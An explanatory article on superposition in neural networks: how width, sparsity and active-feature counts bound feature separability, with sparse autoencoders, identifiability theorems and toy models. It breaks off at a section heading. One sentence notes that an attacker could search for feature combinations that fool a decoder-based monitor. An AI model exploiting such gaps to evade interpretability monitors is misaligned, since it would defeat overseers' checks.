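# How width, training data and parameter count determine whether a neural network's features can be told apart

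## Features, width and the two suspected limits

A neural network turns an input, such as a piece of text, into lists of numbers and transforms those lists layer by layer. The list that a layer produces is called an activation vector, and the number of entries in it is the layer's width, $m$. In a transformer, the kind of network used in current language models, each layer produces one activation vector for every token (a word or a fragment of one). A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, such as the text being in French, the subject of the sentence being plural, or the day in question being a Tuesday. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what networks do from their internal computation, relies on reading features out one at a time.

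Telling features apart is often hard because language models appear to represent far more features than their vectors have entries. The features then share dimensions, so a researcher who reads one feature also picks up traces of others. The amount of mixing depends partly on width. It also depends on the number of distinct training examples, $T$, because the data affect which features a network forms, and on the parameter count, $P$. This is the total number of trained weights, which grows with width, depth and vocabulary.

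### Features as directions

Researchers have no agreed definition of "feature". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because an arbitrary blend of "cat" and "car" would count as a feature just as "cat" does. Restricting features to properties that people understand is too narrow, since a protein-folding network may have found some chemical structure that chemists have no name for. They wrote with the third definition in mind, that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, meaning one coordinate of a layer. They concede that this definition is slightly circular.

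The mathematical content comes from the linear representation hypothesis. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, state it in essentially this form:

$$h \approx f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_n w_n$$

Here $h$ is the activation vector, $n$ is the number of features, $w_i$ is a fixed direction for feature $i$, and $f_i$ is the value of that feature on the current input, which is zero when the property is absent. The value may be a very complicated function of the text, and only the map from values to activation vector is linear. Elhage and colleagues give a practical reason to expect this linearity. The next layer begins with a linear map, so a neuron there can pick out a linearly stored feature in a single step.

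Whether a representation looks linear depends on which features one looks for. Neel Nanda describes an example in a comment that Elhage and colleagues published with their paper. Other researchers had trained a network to predict moves in the board game Othello, and linear probes (linear maps fitted to predict a property from activations) failed to recover whether a square was black or white. This seemed to be evidence against the hypothesis that networks represent features linearly. Nanda tried "my colour" and "opponent's colour" instead, and a linear probe worked.

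Most features are absent from most inputs, as few sentences mention a dog, for instance. This is called sparsity, and it means that the number of features active on a typical input, $k$, is far smaller than $n$. A small example shows why sparsity matters so much. Suppose a network of width 2 takes diary entries as input and represents three features: whether the entry is in French, whether it mentions a dog, and how late in the week it falls. The last feature runs from 1/7 for Monday to 1 for Sunday, and is zero if the entry gives no day. The three feature directions have length 1 and stand 120° apart, an arrangement that Shi and colleagues work through. A feature's readout is the inner product of the activation vector with the feature's direction, passed through a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

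If the entry is in French and nothing else applies, the inner products are 1, −½ and −½. The ReLU deletes the negative ones and the reading is exact. So three features fit in two dimensions, and representing more features than there are dimensions, with overlapping directions, is superposition. The cost is interference, the error in reading one feature that comes from other active features. An entry in French that mentions a dog reads ½ on both. A cleverer decoder can still repair that, because every point of the plane lies between exactly two of the three directions, so only one combination of at most two active features fits it. But when all three are active at value 1, the vectors cancel to zero, and the entry looks identical to a blank one to any decoder whatsoever. Features are separable, then, only relative to a stated kind of decoder and a stated $k$. (Wider spaces are much roomier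 than this: the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $m$.)

### Neurons that respond to several things

Looking at individual neurons instead of directions mostly fails, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that GPT-4 could write short explanations that captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of the about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

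Superposition would account for this, since with more features than neurons, some neurons must serve several features. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues that the two terms are not synonyms. Polysemanticity is the observation that a neuron responds to several features, and superposition is one possible explanation, but rotation alone can also produce it. If two of the diary features are placed with French on the horizontal axis and the dog on the vertical one, each neuron carries one feature. After both directions are rotated by 45°, French alone gives the activation (0.71, 0.71) and a dog alone gives (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons now respond to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, and reversing the rotation restores one feature per neuron. In the residual stream, the running vector that a transformer's layers read from and add to, the architecture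 favours no particular set of axes, so there is little reason to expect one feature per coordinate.

The essay also describes a case where the computation itself calls for neurons that mix features. A small network can approximate the product $xy$ by computing $(x+y)^2/4$ and $(x-y)^2/4$ and subtracting the second from the first. Its neurons will then respond to both $x$ and $y$, although the problem has exactly two dimensions. The essay's author acknowledges not having demonstrated polysemanticity without superposition in a real model, and thinks superposition probably causes a substantial share of the polysemanticity researchers see.

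In the diary example the feature directions are given, but for a trained network researchers have to estimate them from recorded activations. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller model. Its encoder, a linear map followed by a nonlinearity, turns an activation vector into a much longer list of non-negative numbers. Its decoder multiplies each number by a learned direction and adds up the results. Training minimises the squared difference between this sum and the original vector while keeping most of the numbers at zero. The learned directions form a dictionary. Each entry is called a latent, and the number of latents is the dictionary size. If every diary entry had one active feature, the activation vectors would lie on three rays from the origin, and the sparsest description would use one latent for each ray. The method descends from decades of work on sparse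 coding, and by mid-2024 researchers were applying it to models with billions of parameters (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). It is less certain that the method finds the features the network uses. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, asks whether an SAE might merely impose a coordinate system in which activations are easier to describe. Work cited by Shi and colleagues gives this worry some support, since SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

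### Three situations that share the word "dense"

People use "dense" for three quite different troubles, and the diary network can have any of them.

"Dense" properly describes a feature that is active on a large share of inputs. If nearly every diary entry gives a day, then the day feature is dense. The reading for a French entry on the French direction now ranges from 0.93 down to 0.5, depending on the day. A fixed correction would restore the reading if the day feature's value were constant, but it varies. If a dated French entry also mentions a dog, the French and dog readings are both 0.43 on a Monday and fall each day after that. On a Sunday all three features have the value 1, and the entry looks identical to a blank one. Real models also have dense features. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) call a latent dense if it is active on more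 than a tenth of tokens. According to *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), the two densest latents in GPT-2 small always track position in the text. One grows more active later in the context and is active on about 40% of tokens, while the other grows less active as the text goes on and is active on about 35%.

Crowding is a separate problem that can arise even when every feature is rare. If five features are placed in the plane instead of three, as a regular pentagon, neighbours are 72° apart. Levine calculates that when two neighbours are active together, reading one returns 1.31 instead of 1. With twenty features the gap is 18°, and an active feature makes its inactive neighbour read 0.95. The simple decoder is then useless even with one feature active at a time.

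Some features span several dimensions. The days of the week, for example, fit a circle better than a line, because Sunday is next to Monday. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports such circles for days and months in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. No single direction can read the day off a circle. If the seven days are equally spaced on a circle of radius 1, for instance, Tuesday and Sunday both have a projection of 0.62 onto the Monday direction. A feature whose values trace a curve or surface is called a feature manifold.

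Under Engels and colleagues' criterion, a circle is a single feature, not one feature for each coordinate. A candidate splits into smaller features if some rotation and shift turns it into parts that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or parts that are never active together, as with breeds of dog. The coordinates of a circle meet neither condition, since knowing one leaves only two possibilities for the other. Such features still count as linear in a looser sense, because each lies within a flat, low-dimensional subspace.

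The week in Llama-3.1-8B, however, looks more like seven separate states on a circle than a continuous ring. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved activations at constant speed around the weekday ring at an early layer. The output hardly changed near each weekday and changed quickly in between. They also checked whether the gaps between days encode time of day, which earlier results had suggested. Clock times shifted the vector around the ring by at most 6.3°, about as much as an irrelevant phrase like "very rainy", while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. The seven points still span a plane, so the feature remains two-dimensional, but the gaps affect packing. On a continuous ring of radius 1, a French entry with no date coincides with some moment of the week, whereas with seven states the French direction can point into a gap.

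### Four quantities that share the word "dimension"

A similar muddle surrounds "dimension". Width belongs to the layer. The dimension of a single feature is the number of coordinates that its values span. Intrinsic dimension belongs to the whole cloud of activation vectors, and is the number of coordinates that describe the cloud locally, whatever the width. Feature dimensionality, despite its name, is a share between 0 and 1: how much of one dimension the network devotes to a feature. Elhage and colleagues define it as

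$$D_i = \frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat w_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

where $\hat w_i$ is $w_i$ scaled to length 1. For the three directions at 120° this gives 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔ each, and the three shares add up to 2, the width.

| Quantity | Three directions at 120° | The week as a circle, alone in the plane |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 2 | 2 |
| Dimension of a single feature | 1 | 2 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 1 if one feature is active at a time, 2 if two are | 1 for a continuous ring, 0 for seven exact points |
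| Feature dimensionality | ⅔ | the formula covers single directions only |

Intrinsic dimension is the measure most easily misread, because a low value is not evidence that a network represents few features. For example, if twenty features in the plane are active one at a time, their activations form twenty rays, which have intrinsic dimension 1 almost everywhere.

### Too small a model, or the wrong kind of feature

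Two hypotheses might explain why features are so hard to tell apart. The size hypothesis is that features are mixed because the model is too small for them, and a larger model would separate them. The feature hypothesis is that the features themselves are dense or multi-dimensional, so a larger model alone would not help.

The size hypothesis follows naturally from superposition. Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks are, in some sense, noisy simulations of larger, sparser networks in which each feature would have its own neuron. But the hypothesis is nearly circular under their preferred definition of a feature. If a feature is whatever has its own neuron in a large enough network, then enough size separates every feature and no experiment could show otherwise. The hypothesis is testable only under the looser definition of a feature as a property that the network represents in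 its activations. It also needs an assumption about $n$. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that the data might contain ten million features while a model of width 10,000 represents ten of them, or a million. If wider models represent more features, crowding could persist however large $m$ becomes.

Position in the text is a good first piece of evidence for the feature hypothesis. A model has to track how far it is into a sentence to predict the full stop, so this information is relevant at every token, and increasing width does not make it rare. Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents might be an accident of SAE training. They deleted the subspace spanned by an SAE's dense latents from one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with two billion parameters, and trained a new SAE on what remained. Far fewer dense latents appeared than when they deleted the subspace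 spanned by an equal number of sparse latents. This is decent evidence that the density is in the model's activations, but they tested only one small model, so it is unclear whether a larger one would split the same directions into rarer features.

Given enough width, even a dense feature can have a direction perpendicular to all the others, and anyone who knew that direction could read the feature perfectly. But it may be impossible to identify that direction from the activations. Two sparse features on perpendicular axes produce a cross-shaped cloud of activations whose arms point along the features. Two features that are always active, with independent, normally distributed values of equal variance, produce a round cloud that looks the same along every pair of perpendicular axes. Shi and colleagues distinguish the claim that some decoder can recover a feature's value from the claim that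 one can identify its direction from the activations. Extra width helps much more obviously with recovering the value than with identifying the direction.

Both hypotheses can be right, for different features. If the diary network is widened from two dimensions to four, the features for French and the dog can each have an axis perpendicular to the plane of the week, which ends their interference. The day of the week still takes two coordinates, and it is still active on every entry if the diarist dates them all.

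## How many features a given width can keep apart

A researcher who already knows the direction of every feature only has to read the values off an activation vector. This worked for the diary network's three features in two dimensions, even though every pair of directions overlapped by ½. A layer of width 1,000 can hold far more than the few thousand features that the two-dimensional case might suggest, because high-dimensional spaces contain enormous numbers of almost perpendicular directions.

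### Almost perpendicular directions

Tossing coins is enough to find them. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use a standard construction in which a coin toss decides whether each coordinate of a direction is $1/\sqrt m$ or $-1/\sqrt m$. Every direction then has length exactly 1. The overlap of two directions, meaning their inner product, is the average of $m$ numbers that are +1 or −1 with equal chance, so most of it cancels. By Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on such averages, the overlap exceeds a size $\mu$ with probability at most $2e^{-m\mu^2/2}$. Since $n$ directions form fewer than $n^2/2$ pairs, the chance that any pair exceeds $\mu$ is below $n^2e^{-m\mu^2/2}$. If this number is at most 1, some outcome of the coin tosses has no bad pair at all, so a suitable set of directions exists for every $n$ up to

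$$n = e^{m\mu^2/4}$$

At width 1,000, with overlaps of up to 0.2 (angles between 78° and 102°), this gives about 22,000 directions. At width 4,000 it gives about $2\times10^{17}$. The permitted overlap matters as much as the width. Halving it to 0.1 at width 4,000 reduces the guaranteed number to about 22,000 again.

There is also a floor under the overlap that no arrangement can beat. To derive it, put all the inner products into an $n \times n$ matrix. The diagonal entries are 1, so the eigenvalues add up to $n$, and at most $m$ of them are non-zero because the directions live in $m$ dimensions. The squares of all the entries add up to the same total as the squares of the eigenvalues. That total is smallest when the $m$ eigenvalues are equal, which makes it $n^2/m$. The diagonal accounts for $n$ of this, and the rest falls on the $n(n-1)$ overlaps. The largest overlap is at least the root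 of their mean square:

$$\max_{i\neq j}\lvert w_i\cdot w_j\rvert \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}}$$

This is the Welch bound. For three features in the plane it equals ½, so the diary network's 120° arrangement is the best possible. At width 1,000, it is 0.0300 for 10,000 features and 0.0316 for a million, which matches $1/\sqrt m$ to three figures. Once features far outnumber dimensions, adding more hardly raises the bound. Random directions have a mean squared overlap of exactly $1/m$, so even an ideal arrangement would barely lower the average. It can reduce the largest overlaps, since for 10,000 random directions at width 1,000 the coin-toss argument only bounds the largest overlap at about 0.19.

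### What one readout picks up

Pairwise overlap is not yet interference, because a readout picks up every active feature at once. If the active features all have value 1, the reading on an inactive feature's direction is the sum of $k$ overlaps. For random directions each overlap has mean zero and variance $1/m$, and the variances add up to $k/m$. The reading of a feature that should be zero therefore has a standard deviation of

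$$\sqrt{k/m}$$

An active feature's reading is off by nearly the same amount, as it suffers from the other $k-1$. The total number of features does not appear in this expression. It matters only because a decoder has $n$ readings to get right, and with more readings it is likelier that one of them goes far astray. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, makes this precise. Without noise, every reading lies within $\varepsilon$ of its true value with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

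$$m \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}$$

If ten features are active, the failure rate is 1%, and the tolerance is ½, which is enough to tell a feature of value 1 from an absent one, the formula gives a width of 1,161 for 10,000 features and 1,529 for a million. The required width therefore grows by only about a third when the total number of features grows a hundredfold, but it is proportional to the number of active features.

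The size hypothesis therefore needs revising, because a network can keep adding features without much crowding as long as a typical input does not activate more of them. Dense features add a lot of crowding because they count towards $k$, the number of features active at once, on nearly every input. If a layer has ten rare features active at a time and acquires forty dense ones, $k$ goes from 10 to 50 although the total number of features, $n$, has hardly changed.

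Vompa compared the theory with simulations at widths from 64 to 512, using 40,000 trials for each setting, and found that a normal approximation closely matched the observed failure rate once failures were rare. However, the simulated directions were random, regardless of which features occur together. In real text, "Christmas" and "December" tend to appear in the same passages, and work that Vompa cites suggests that such features can take similar directions, so that interference moves each reading toward its correct value. This helps on ordinary sentences but presumably makes the features in "Christmas in July" harder to read.

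### Explaining the whole vector at once

The simple readout treats the other features as unknown noise, but a decoder that has identified one active feature could subtract its contribution before reading the next. Sparse optimisation exploits this by looking for a small set of features that together reproduce the activation vector. One version, basis pursuit, picks the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values from all the lists that would give the observed vector.

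This kind of decoder belongs to compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing concerned with recovering long sparse lists from few measurements. Its classical result from 2006, which Garg and colleagues restate, is that suitable directions let basis pursuit recover every combination of $k$ active features exactly at a width of order

$$m \sim k\,\ln(n/k)$$

Restricted isometry is a sufficient condition on the directions. It requires that no combination of up to $2k$ of them be much longer or shorter than its vector of coefficients. The limit is $2k$ because two inputs with $k$ active features each can differ in up to $2k$ values, and if the combination of directions given by that difference had length zero, both inputs would produce the same vector. Random directions satisfy the condition with high probability at this width. Wide spacing alone does not guarantee it, since the diary network's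 three directions are spread as evenly as possible and still cancel when all three features are active.

The expression $k\ln(n/k)$ is roughly the logarithm of the number of ways to choose which $k$ of $n$ features are active. That number is at most about $(en/k)^k$, whose logarithm is $k\ln(n/k)+k$. If each coordinate has limited precision, it can carry only a limited amount of information, so the width has to grow with this logarithm. With unlimited precision, a single coordinate could in principle encode everything. Vompa discusses a less extreme alternative, a memory that stores the $k$ largest values with their index numbers, at a width of only order $k$. But a small error in an index number would point to an entirely different feature, while a sum of directions would give only slightly different readings. A code with such jumps is also very hard to learn by gradient descent.

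The table compares the two decoders for 10,000 features. The middle columns describe the simple readout at width 1,000 with a threshold of ½, using the normal approximation. The last column gives the compressed-sensing expression but omits its constant factor, which is of order one.

| Active features $k$ | Standard deviation of interference | Absent features that read above ½ | $k\ln(n/k)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
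| 10 | 0.10 | 0.003 per input | 69 |
| 50 | 0.22 | about 130 | 265 |
| 200 | 0.45 | about 1,290 | 782 |
| 500 | 0.71 | about 2,280 | 1,498 |

With ten active features, the simple readout makes a false report on about one input in 350. With fifty, it reports about 130 absent features alongside the fifty that are present, although the compressed-sensing estimate of the necessary width is only 265 dimensions. So over a wide range, the activation vector determines the features but the simple readout fails to recover them. At 500 active features, even sparse optimisation needs more than the available width. Whether it works at 200 depends on the constant in the estimate, because with a constant of 2 instead of 1 it would need 1,565 dimensions and fail too.

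### One linear map for every combination

Linear probes and weight matrices read features through a linear map, without a sparse optimiser. Garg and colleagues therefore ask how wide a layer must be for one fixed linear map to recover every combination of $k$ active features, out of $n$ in total, to within a fixed error. A width of order $k^2\log n$ is enough, and a width of order $(k^2/\log k)\log(n/k)$ is necessary. Shi and colleagues describe this as nearly quadratic, which refers to the dependence on $k$. The required width grows only logarithmically with $n$, so for a fixed $k$ the number of features that fit can still grow exponentially with width.

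Vompa's bound also concerns a linear readout, but it grows only linearly in $k$ because it doesn't require the readout to work for every combination of features. In most combinations the overlaps have mixed signs and partly cancel, so $k$ overlaps of size $1/\sqrt m$ add up to about $\sqrt{k/m}$. Keeping that sum below a fixed tolerance takes a width proportional to $k$. In some combinations, though, all the overlaps shift one reading in the same direction and add up to $k/\sqrt m$, so staying below the tolerance takes a width proportional to $k^2$.

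A small example in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) shows the gap. It places 50 directions in 25 dimensions so that every pair overlaps by exactly 1/7 in size, which attains the Welch bound. The decoder reads each direction, subtracts a threshold and applies a ReLU. With three active features of value 1, an absent feature reads at most 3/7 and a present one at least 5/7, so a threshold in between always works. With four, an absent feature and a present one can both read 4/7, so no single threshold works for every combination. The paper proves that combinations that produce these worst-case readings occur in any arrangement of this kind with more than $m+1$ features. Yet its own illustration has six active features, and a threshold at 6/7 picks out exactly those six.

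When features far outnumber dimensions, the worst-case limit in such arrangements is about $\sqrt m/2$ active features, or 16 at width 1,000. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that the decoder can handle on the order of $m/\log n$ randomly chosen active features if the directions are spread evenly enough. This average-case limit is enough for describing what a model does on ordinary text, but the worst-case limit matters for a monitor that somebody is trying to fool, since an attacker can search for combinations of features that the decoder gets wrong.

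The necessary width was the harder half of Garg and colleagues' result to prove, because a probe need not point along the feature it reads. Suppose the plane holds only French, at (1, 0), and the dog, 60° away. The two directions overlap by ½. A probe along (1, −0.58) is perpendicular to the dog's direction, so it reads French exactly, whether or not the dog is present. Only the overlap between a feature's probe and the other features' directions has to be small.

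Garg and colleagues construct an extreme case by adding one large shared vector to every feature direction and a second one to every probe. All the feature directions then point almost the same way, and each probe is almost perpendicular to the feature it reads, but the readout still works at a width of the same order. A high cosine similarity between two feature directions therefore doesn't prove crowding. This construction is no longer possible if directions and probes must all have length close to 1.

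No choice of probes removes the need for nearly quadratic width. The overlaps between $n$ probes and $n$ directions form a matrix of rank at most $m$, with entries near 1 on the diagonal. A theorem of Noga Alon shows that such a matrix has a large entry off the diagonal if its rank is too small. Garg and colleagues apply this to every large enough subset of the features and find so many interfering pairs that some probe responds noticeably to $2k$ other features. At least $k$ of those responses have the same sign, so they add up and make the probe's reading inaccurate when an input activates those $k$ features.

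### What a nonlinearity adds

Garg and colleagues prove that, for features that are either on or off, adding a bias and a ReLU to the probes does not much reduce the width needed in the worst case. This is because a ReLU never reverses the order of two readings, so it cannot separate inputs that no threshold on the linear reading could separate.

It would be a mistake to conclude that the nonlinearity is useless. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest possible case, two features in one dimension. One points to +1 and the other to −1, and each is independently active, with value 1, on a share $p$ of inputs. The activation is the difference $h=f_1-f_2$. A ReLU decoder reads the first feature as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. It errs only when both are active and cancel, which happens on a share $p^2$ of inputs. The variance of each feature is $p(1-p)$, so the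 explained share of the variance is

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1-\frac{p}{1-p}$$

At $p=0.01$ this is 0.99, and it approaches 1 as the features become rarer. The best linear decoder explains exactly half of the variance, however rare the features are. When only the second feature is active, a linear readout of the first gives a negative number, which a linear decoder cannot set to zero. The value of 0.99 is consistent with the worst-case result because the two features still cancel when both are active, but this happens too rarely to affect the average much.

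The cap of one half follows from a general rule. Shi and colleagues show that for $n$ uncorrelated features of equal variance at width $m$, even the best linear readout leaves a total error equal to the variance of $n-m$ features, so on average it explains at most $m/n$ of each feature's variance. Sparsity does not help, because the argument depends only on variances and correlations. For 10,000 features at width 1,000, the best linear readout leaves 90% of the variance unexplained, even if only ten features are active at a time.

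Thresholding the simple readout almost never fails in this situation, despite the large total error. With ten active features, each of the 9,990 absent ones gets a squared error of about 0.01. These errors add up to about 100, while the ten real signals contribute only 10, but a threshold removes nearly all of the errors because each one is small. Shi and colleagues point out that a poor score for a linear probe does not show that a feature is missing from the representation.

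Standard SAEs sit on the linear side of this divide. Their encoder is one linear map followed by a nonlinearity, so it inherits the worst-case limit, and Vompa argues that a language model could hold features in denser superposition than such an encoder can read. Transformers can in principle carry out iterative decoding over several layers, although this is only a proof that suitable weights exist. Vompa proposes an SAE that decodes iteratively as well: it compares its first reconstruction with the activation vector, corrects the feature values, keeps the $k$ largest, and repeats. A feature that only such a procedure can read is, on the other hand, of limited use to the very next layer, which has a single linear map and a nonlinearity to work with. (Computing new features from stored ones takes more width than storing them.)

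### When nobody knows the directions

These results all assume that the feature directions are known or can be chosen freely. In a real network, training sets the directions and may drop some features altogether, and a researcher sees only the activations. Reconstructing those activations well does not prove that a dictionary contains the right directions. Cui and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, derived the exact optimum of SAE training in certain model settings and found that it recovers the true features only under stringent sparsity. Klindt and colleagues, also covered in that survey, divide the problem into three parts: identifiability theory (when data determine the hidden features at all), compressed-sensing guarantees for reading those features, and measures of how interpretable the result is.

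*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) makes the strongest case for identifiability. It assumes that activations are sums of at most $k$ out of $n$ fixed directions, with non-negative values, and that no combination of up to $2k$ directions comes close to cancelling. It also assumes that every set of $k$ features occurs together, with values varied enough to fill all $k$ dimensions. Under these assumptions, no rival dictionary describes all activations exactly with fewer active entries per input, and a rival with fewer entries in total must use at least twice as many active ones on some input. At the same dictionary size and the same $k$, only the true dictionary describes all activations exactly.

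They compare features to words. Somebody who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every morning could save effort by coining one word for the pair. But to report a tree alone, that person would need the new word plus another to say that the sidewalk is missing. In a sufficiently varied world, such compound words are inefficient.

The richness condition is very demanding. With 10,000 features and 50 active at a time, there are about $10^{135}$ combinations, more than any corpus could contain. A second theorem by Peng and colleagues requires a considerably weaker condition. It covers dictionaries that are too small to reproduce the activations exactly, as SAE dictionaries normally are. For every pair of features, some inputs must activate the first without the second, and others the second without the first. A near-optimal small dictionary then approximately recovers the most prevalent features, and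 larger ones recover more of them. The theorem also requires the permitted number of active latents to suit the data, and it does not guarantee that SAE training gets close enough to the optimum. If the diarist mentions the dog only in French and writes French only about the dog, the two features always occur together and cannot be separated.

This second theorem has testable consequences. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two large embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the features found by SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had a match in all five larger sizes. Pairs of SAEs trained on different kinds of data shared 26% to 59% of their features. With principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, most pairs shared none and no pair shared more than 15%. Some broad features disappeared as the dictionary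 grew, apparently split into narrower ones, and then came back at larger sizes.

This is fairly good evidence against the view that SAE features are arbitrary, but it doesn't show that the theory's assumptions hold. A latent can be stable across dictionary sizes because the texts have a stable structure, even if the model doesn't compute with that direction. About 30% of the features in the smaller dictionaries did not persist. Earlier work that Peng and colleagues cite found that SAEs can learn different features when only the random starting point changes.

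Sparsity is not the only possible clue to a direction. Liu (2025), in *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition*, looks at how an output responds to activations instead of how the activations are distributed. The output is a sum

$$F(x)=\sigma_1(v_1\cdot x)+\dots+\sigma_n(v_n\cdot x)$$

in which each term depends on the input only through one unknown direction $v_i$, and each response function $\sigma_i$ may have almost any shape. The researcher may choose inputs $x$ freely and observe the output with a small error. Liu proves that an efficient algorithm can then recover every direction whose response is noticeably nonlinear, up to its sign, even when features outnumber dimensions. The directions may overlap heavily, as long as no two are nearly identical.

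The method relies on the Fourier transform, which rewrites a function as a sum of waves. A function that varies along only one direction is a sum of waves travelling along that direction, so each feature occupies a single line through the origin in the transform. The algorithm searches for these lines by measuring how much of the transform lies in a region and subdividing the regions that are not empty. It cannot find features with linear responses, because any number of linear terms add up to a single linear term. For example, $2x+3y$ could come from two features on the axes or from one feature in between.

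Liu's theorem is encouraging for the feature hypothesis. Two normally distributed features that are always active form a round cloud of activations, and nobody can recover their directions from the cloud alone. The theorem makes no assumption about how the activations are distributed, so such features can still be recovered if the network responds to them nonlinearly and the researcher can choose the inputs. Choosing the inputs is essential, since there is strong evidence that no efficient general method exists for a researcher who only observes random ones. The network in the theorem is also much simpler than the many layers that follow an activation vector in a language model, because it only sums responses that each depend on one direction. A response to the position on the weekday circle would at best appear as several directions in the same plane, and the researcher would still have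 to notice that they belong together.

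## Which features training keeps as width grows

The bounds on width describe what is possible with well-chosen directions. In a trained network, gradient descent sets the directions by changing the weights in small steps that lower a loss. It may leave some features without a direction. Researchers study this in the toy model of superposition from Elhage and colleagues, which is small enough to inspect completely.

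The model's input is a list $x$ of $n$ feature values. A matrix $W$ compresses the list into a vector $h$ of width $m$, and the same matrix, transposed, has to rebuild the list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\mathsf T}h + b)$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction $w_i$ of feature $i$. The readout is the one from the diary network, except that the model adds a bias $b_i$ before the ReLU. Training minimises the average of

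$$\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-y_i)^2$$

where the importance $I_i$ sets how heavily errors on feature $i$ count. In the original experiments each feature is active on a share $p$ of inputs, with a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Data are unlimited, since a computer can generate fresh inputs at every step. The columns of $W$ may have any length, and a length near zero means that the model has dropped the feature.

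### Dropping, sharing or dedicating a dimension

Representing one more feature lowers the loss on that feature but adds interference to the others. Without the ReLU, once the model represents $m$ features, the interference from adding another always raises the loss more than representing that feature lowers it. The model therefore represents the $m$ most important features in perpendicular directions and drops the rest. The ReLU model does the same when every feature is always active. As features become active less often, it starts to represent them in overlapping directions, beginning with the least important.

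The smallest case has two features and one dimension. The first feature has importance 1, and the second has importance $I$. If the model has no bias, the three obvious solutions are easy to compare. Dropping the second feature costs $Ip/3$, because the mean square of a value between 0 and 1 is ⅓. Dropping the first costs $p/3$. The model can also point the features in opposite directions, which causes errors only when both are active. Each reading is then off by the smaller of the two values, whose mean square is ⅙, so sharing costs $(1+I)p^2/6$. Sharing therefore beats dropping the second feature if

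$$p < \frac{2I}{1+I}$$

The threshold is 0.18 at both $I=0.1$ and $I=10$. When the features are active more often than that, the model drops the second feature at $I=0.1$, because the interference it causes outweighs the benefit of representing it. At $I=10$, the model drops the first feature instead and uses the whole dimension for the second.

Elhage and colleagues mapped these outcomes by calculation and by training ten models at each setting. In both maps, the outcome switches abruptly between dropping, sharing and dedicating. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath described another solution for the model without a bias. If both features are important and often active, both weights can settle near 0.71 with the same sign. The vector then holds only the sum of the two values, so no decoder can tell the features apart.

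Language models seem to have a similar mixture. According to the survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), Gurnee and colleagues found many features in superposition in early layers and some neurons dedicated to single high-level features in middle layers.

### Fractions of a dimension

If five equally important features are each active on 5% of inputs and share a plane, training arranges them as a regular pentagon. Each direction has two neighbours at 72° and two more distant ones at 144°, so the feature dimensionality of each feature, its share of a dimension, is

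$$D_i=\frac{1}{1+2\cos^2 72^\circ+2\cos^2 144^\circ}=\frac{1}{1+0.19+1.31}=\frac25$$

and the five shares add up to the two available dimensions.

In the pentagon, a feature active with value 1 interferes with the readings of the other four. The two distant features read −0.81, which the ReLU sets to zero. The two neighbours read +0.31, which training counters with a slightly negative bias. Since the bias also lowers true readings, the directions grow slightly longer than 1 to compensate. The other four directions move away from a feature that becomes more frequent and toward one that becomes rarer. If it becomes rare enough, the pentagon collapses into two opposite pairs and the model no longer represents the rare feature.

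With 400 identical features in 30 dimensions, the features' shares of a dimension cluster at particular fractions: ¾ for tetrahedra, ⅔ for triangles, ½ for opposite pairs, ⅖ for pentagons, ⅜ for a twisted cube called a square antiprism, and 0 for dropped features. Doubling the width doubles the number of features the model learns. Elhage and colleagues suspect that some of this geometry is peculiar to the toy model, and a different loss produces different shapes.

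In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) call feature dimensionality "capacity" and treat it as a budget, with the capacities of all features adding up to at most $m$. In the best allocation, a small increase in capacity would lower the loss by the same amount for every feature that has only part of a dimension. Very important features get a full dimension, unimportant ones get none, and those in between may share dimensions.

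Whether features share at all depends on the kurtosis of their values, which is the mean fourth power divided by the square of the mean square. Shi and colleagues explain that, for independent features with mean zero in a quadratic version of the toy model, sharing can reduce the loss only if the kurtosis is above 3, the value for a normal distribution. A feature that takes the values +1 and −1 equally often on a share $p$ of inputs, and is zero otherwise, has a kurtosis of $1/p$, so sharing is possible if it is active on less than a third of inputs. This fits the intuition that only rare features share well, but the threshold may not hold for other losses.

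### Ten thousand features

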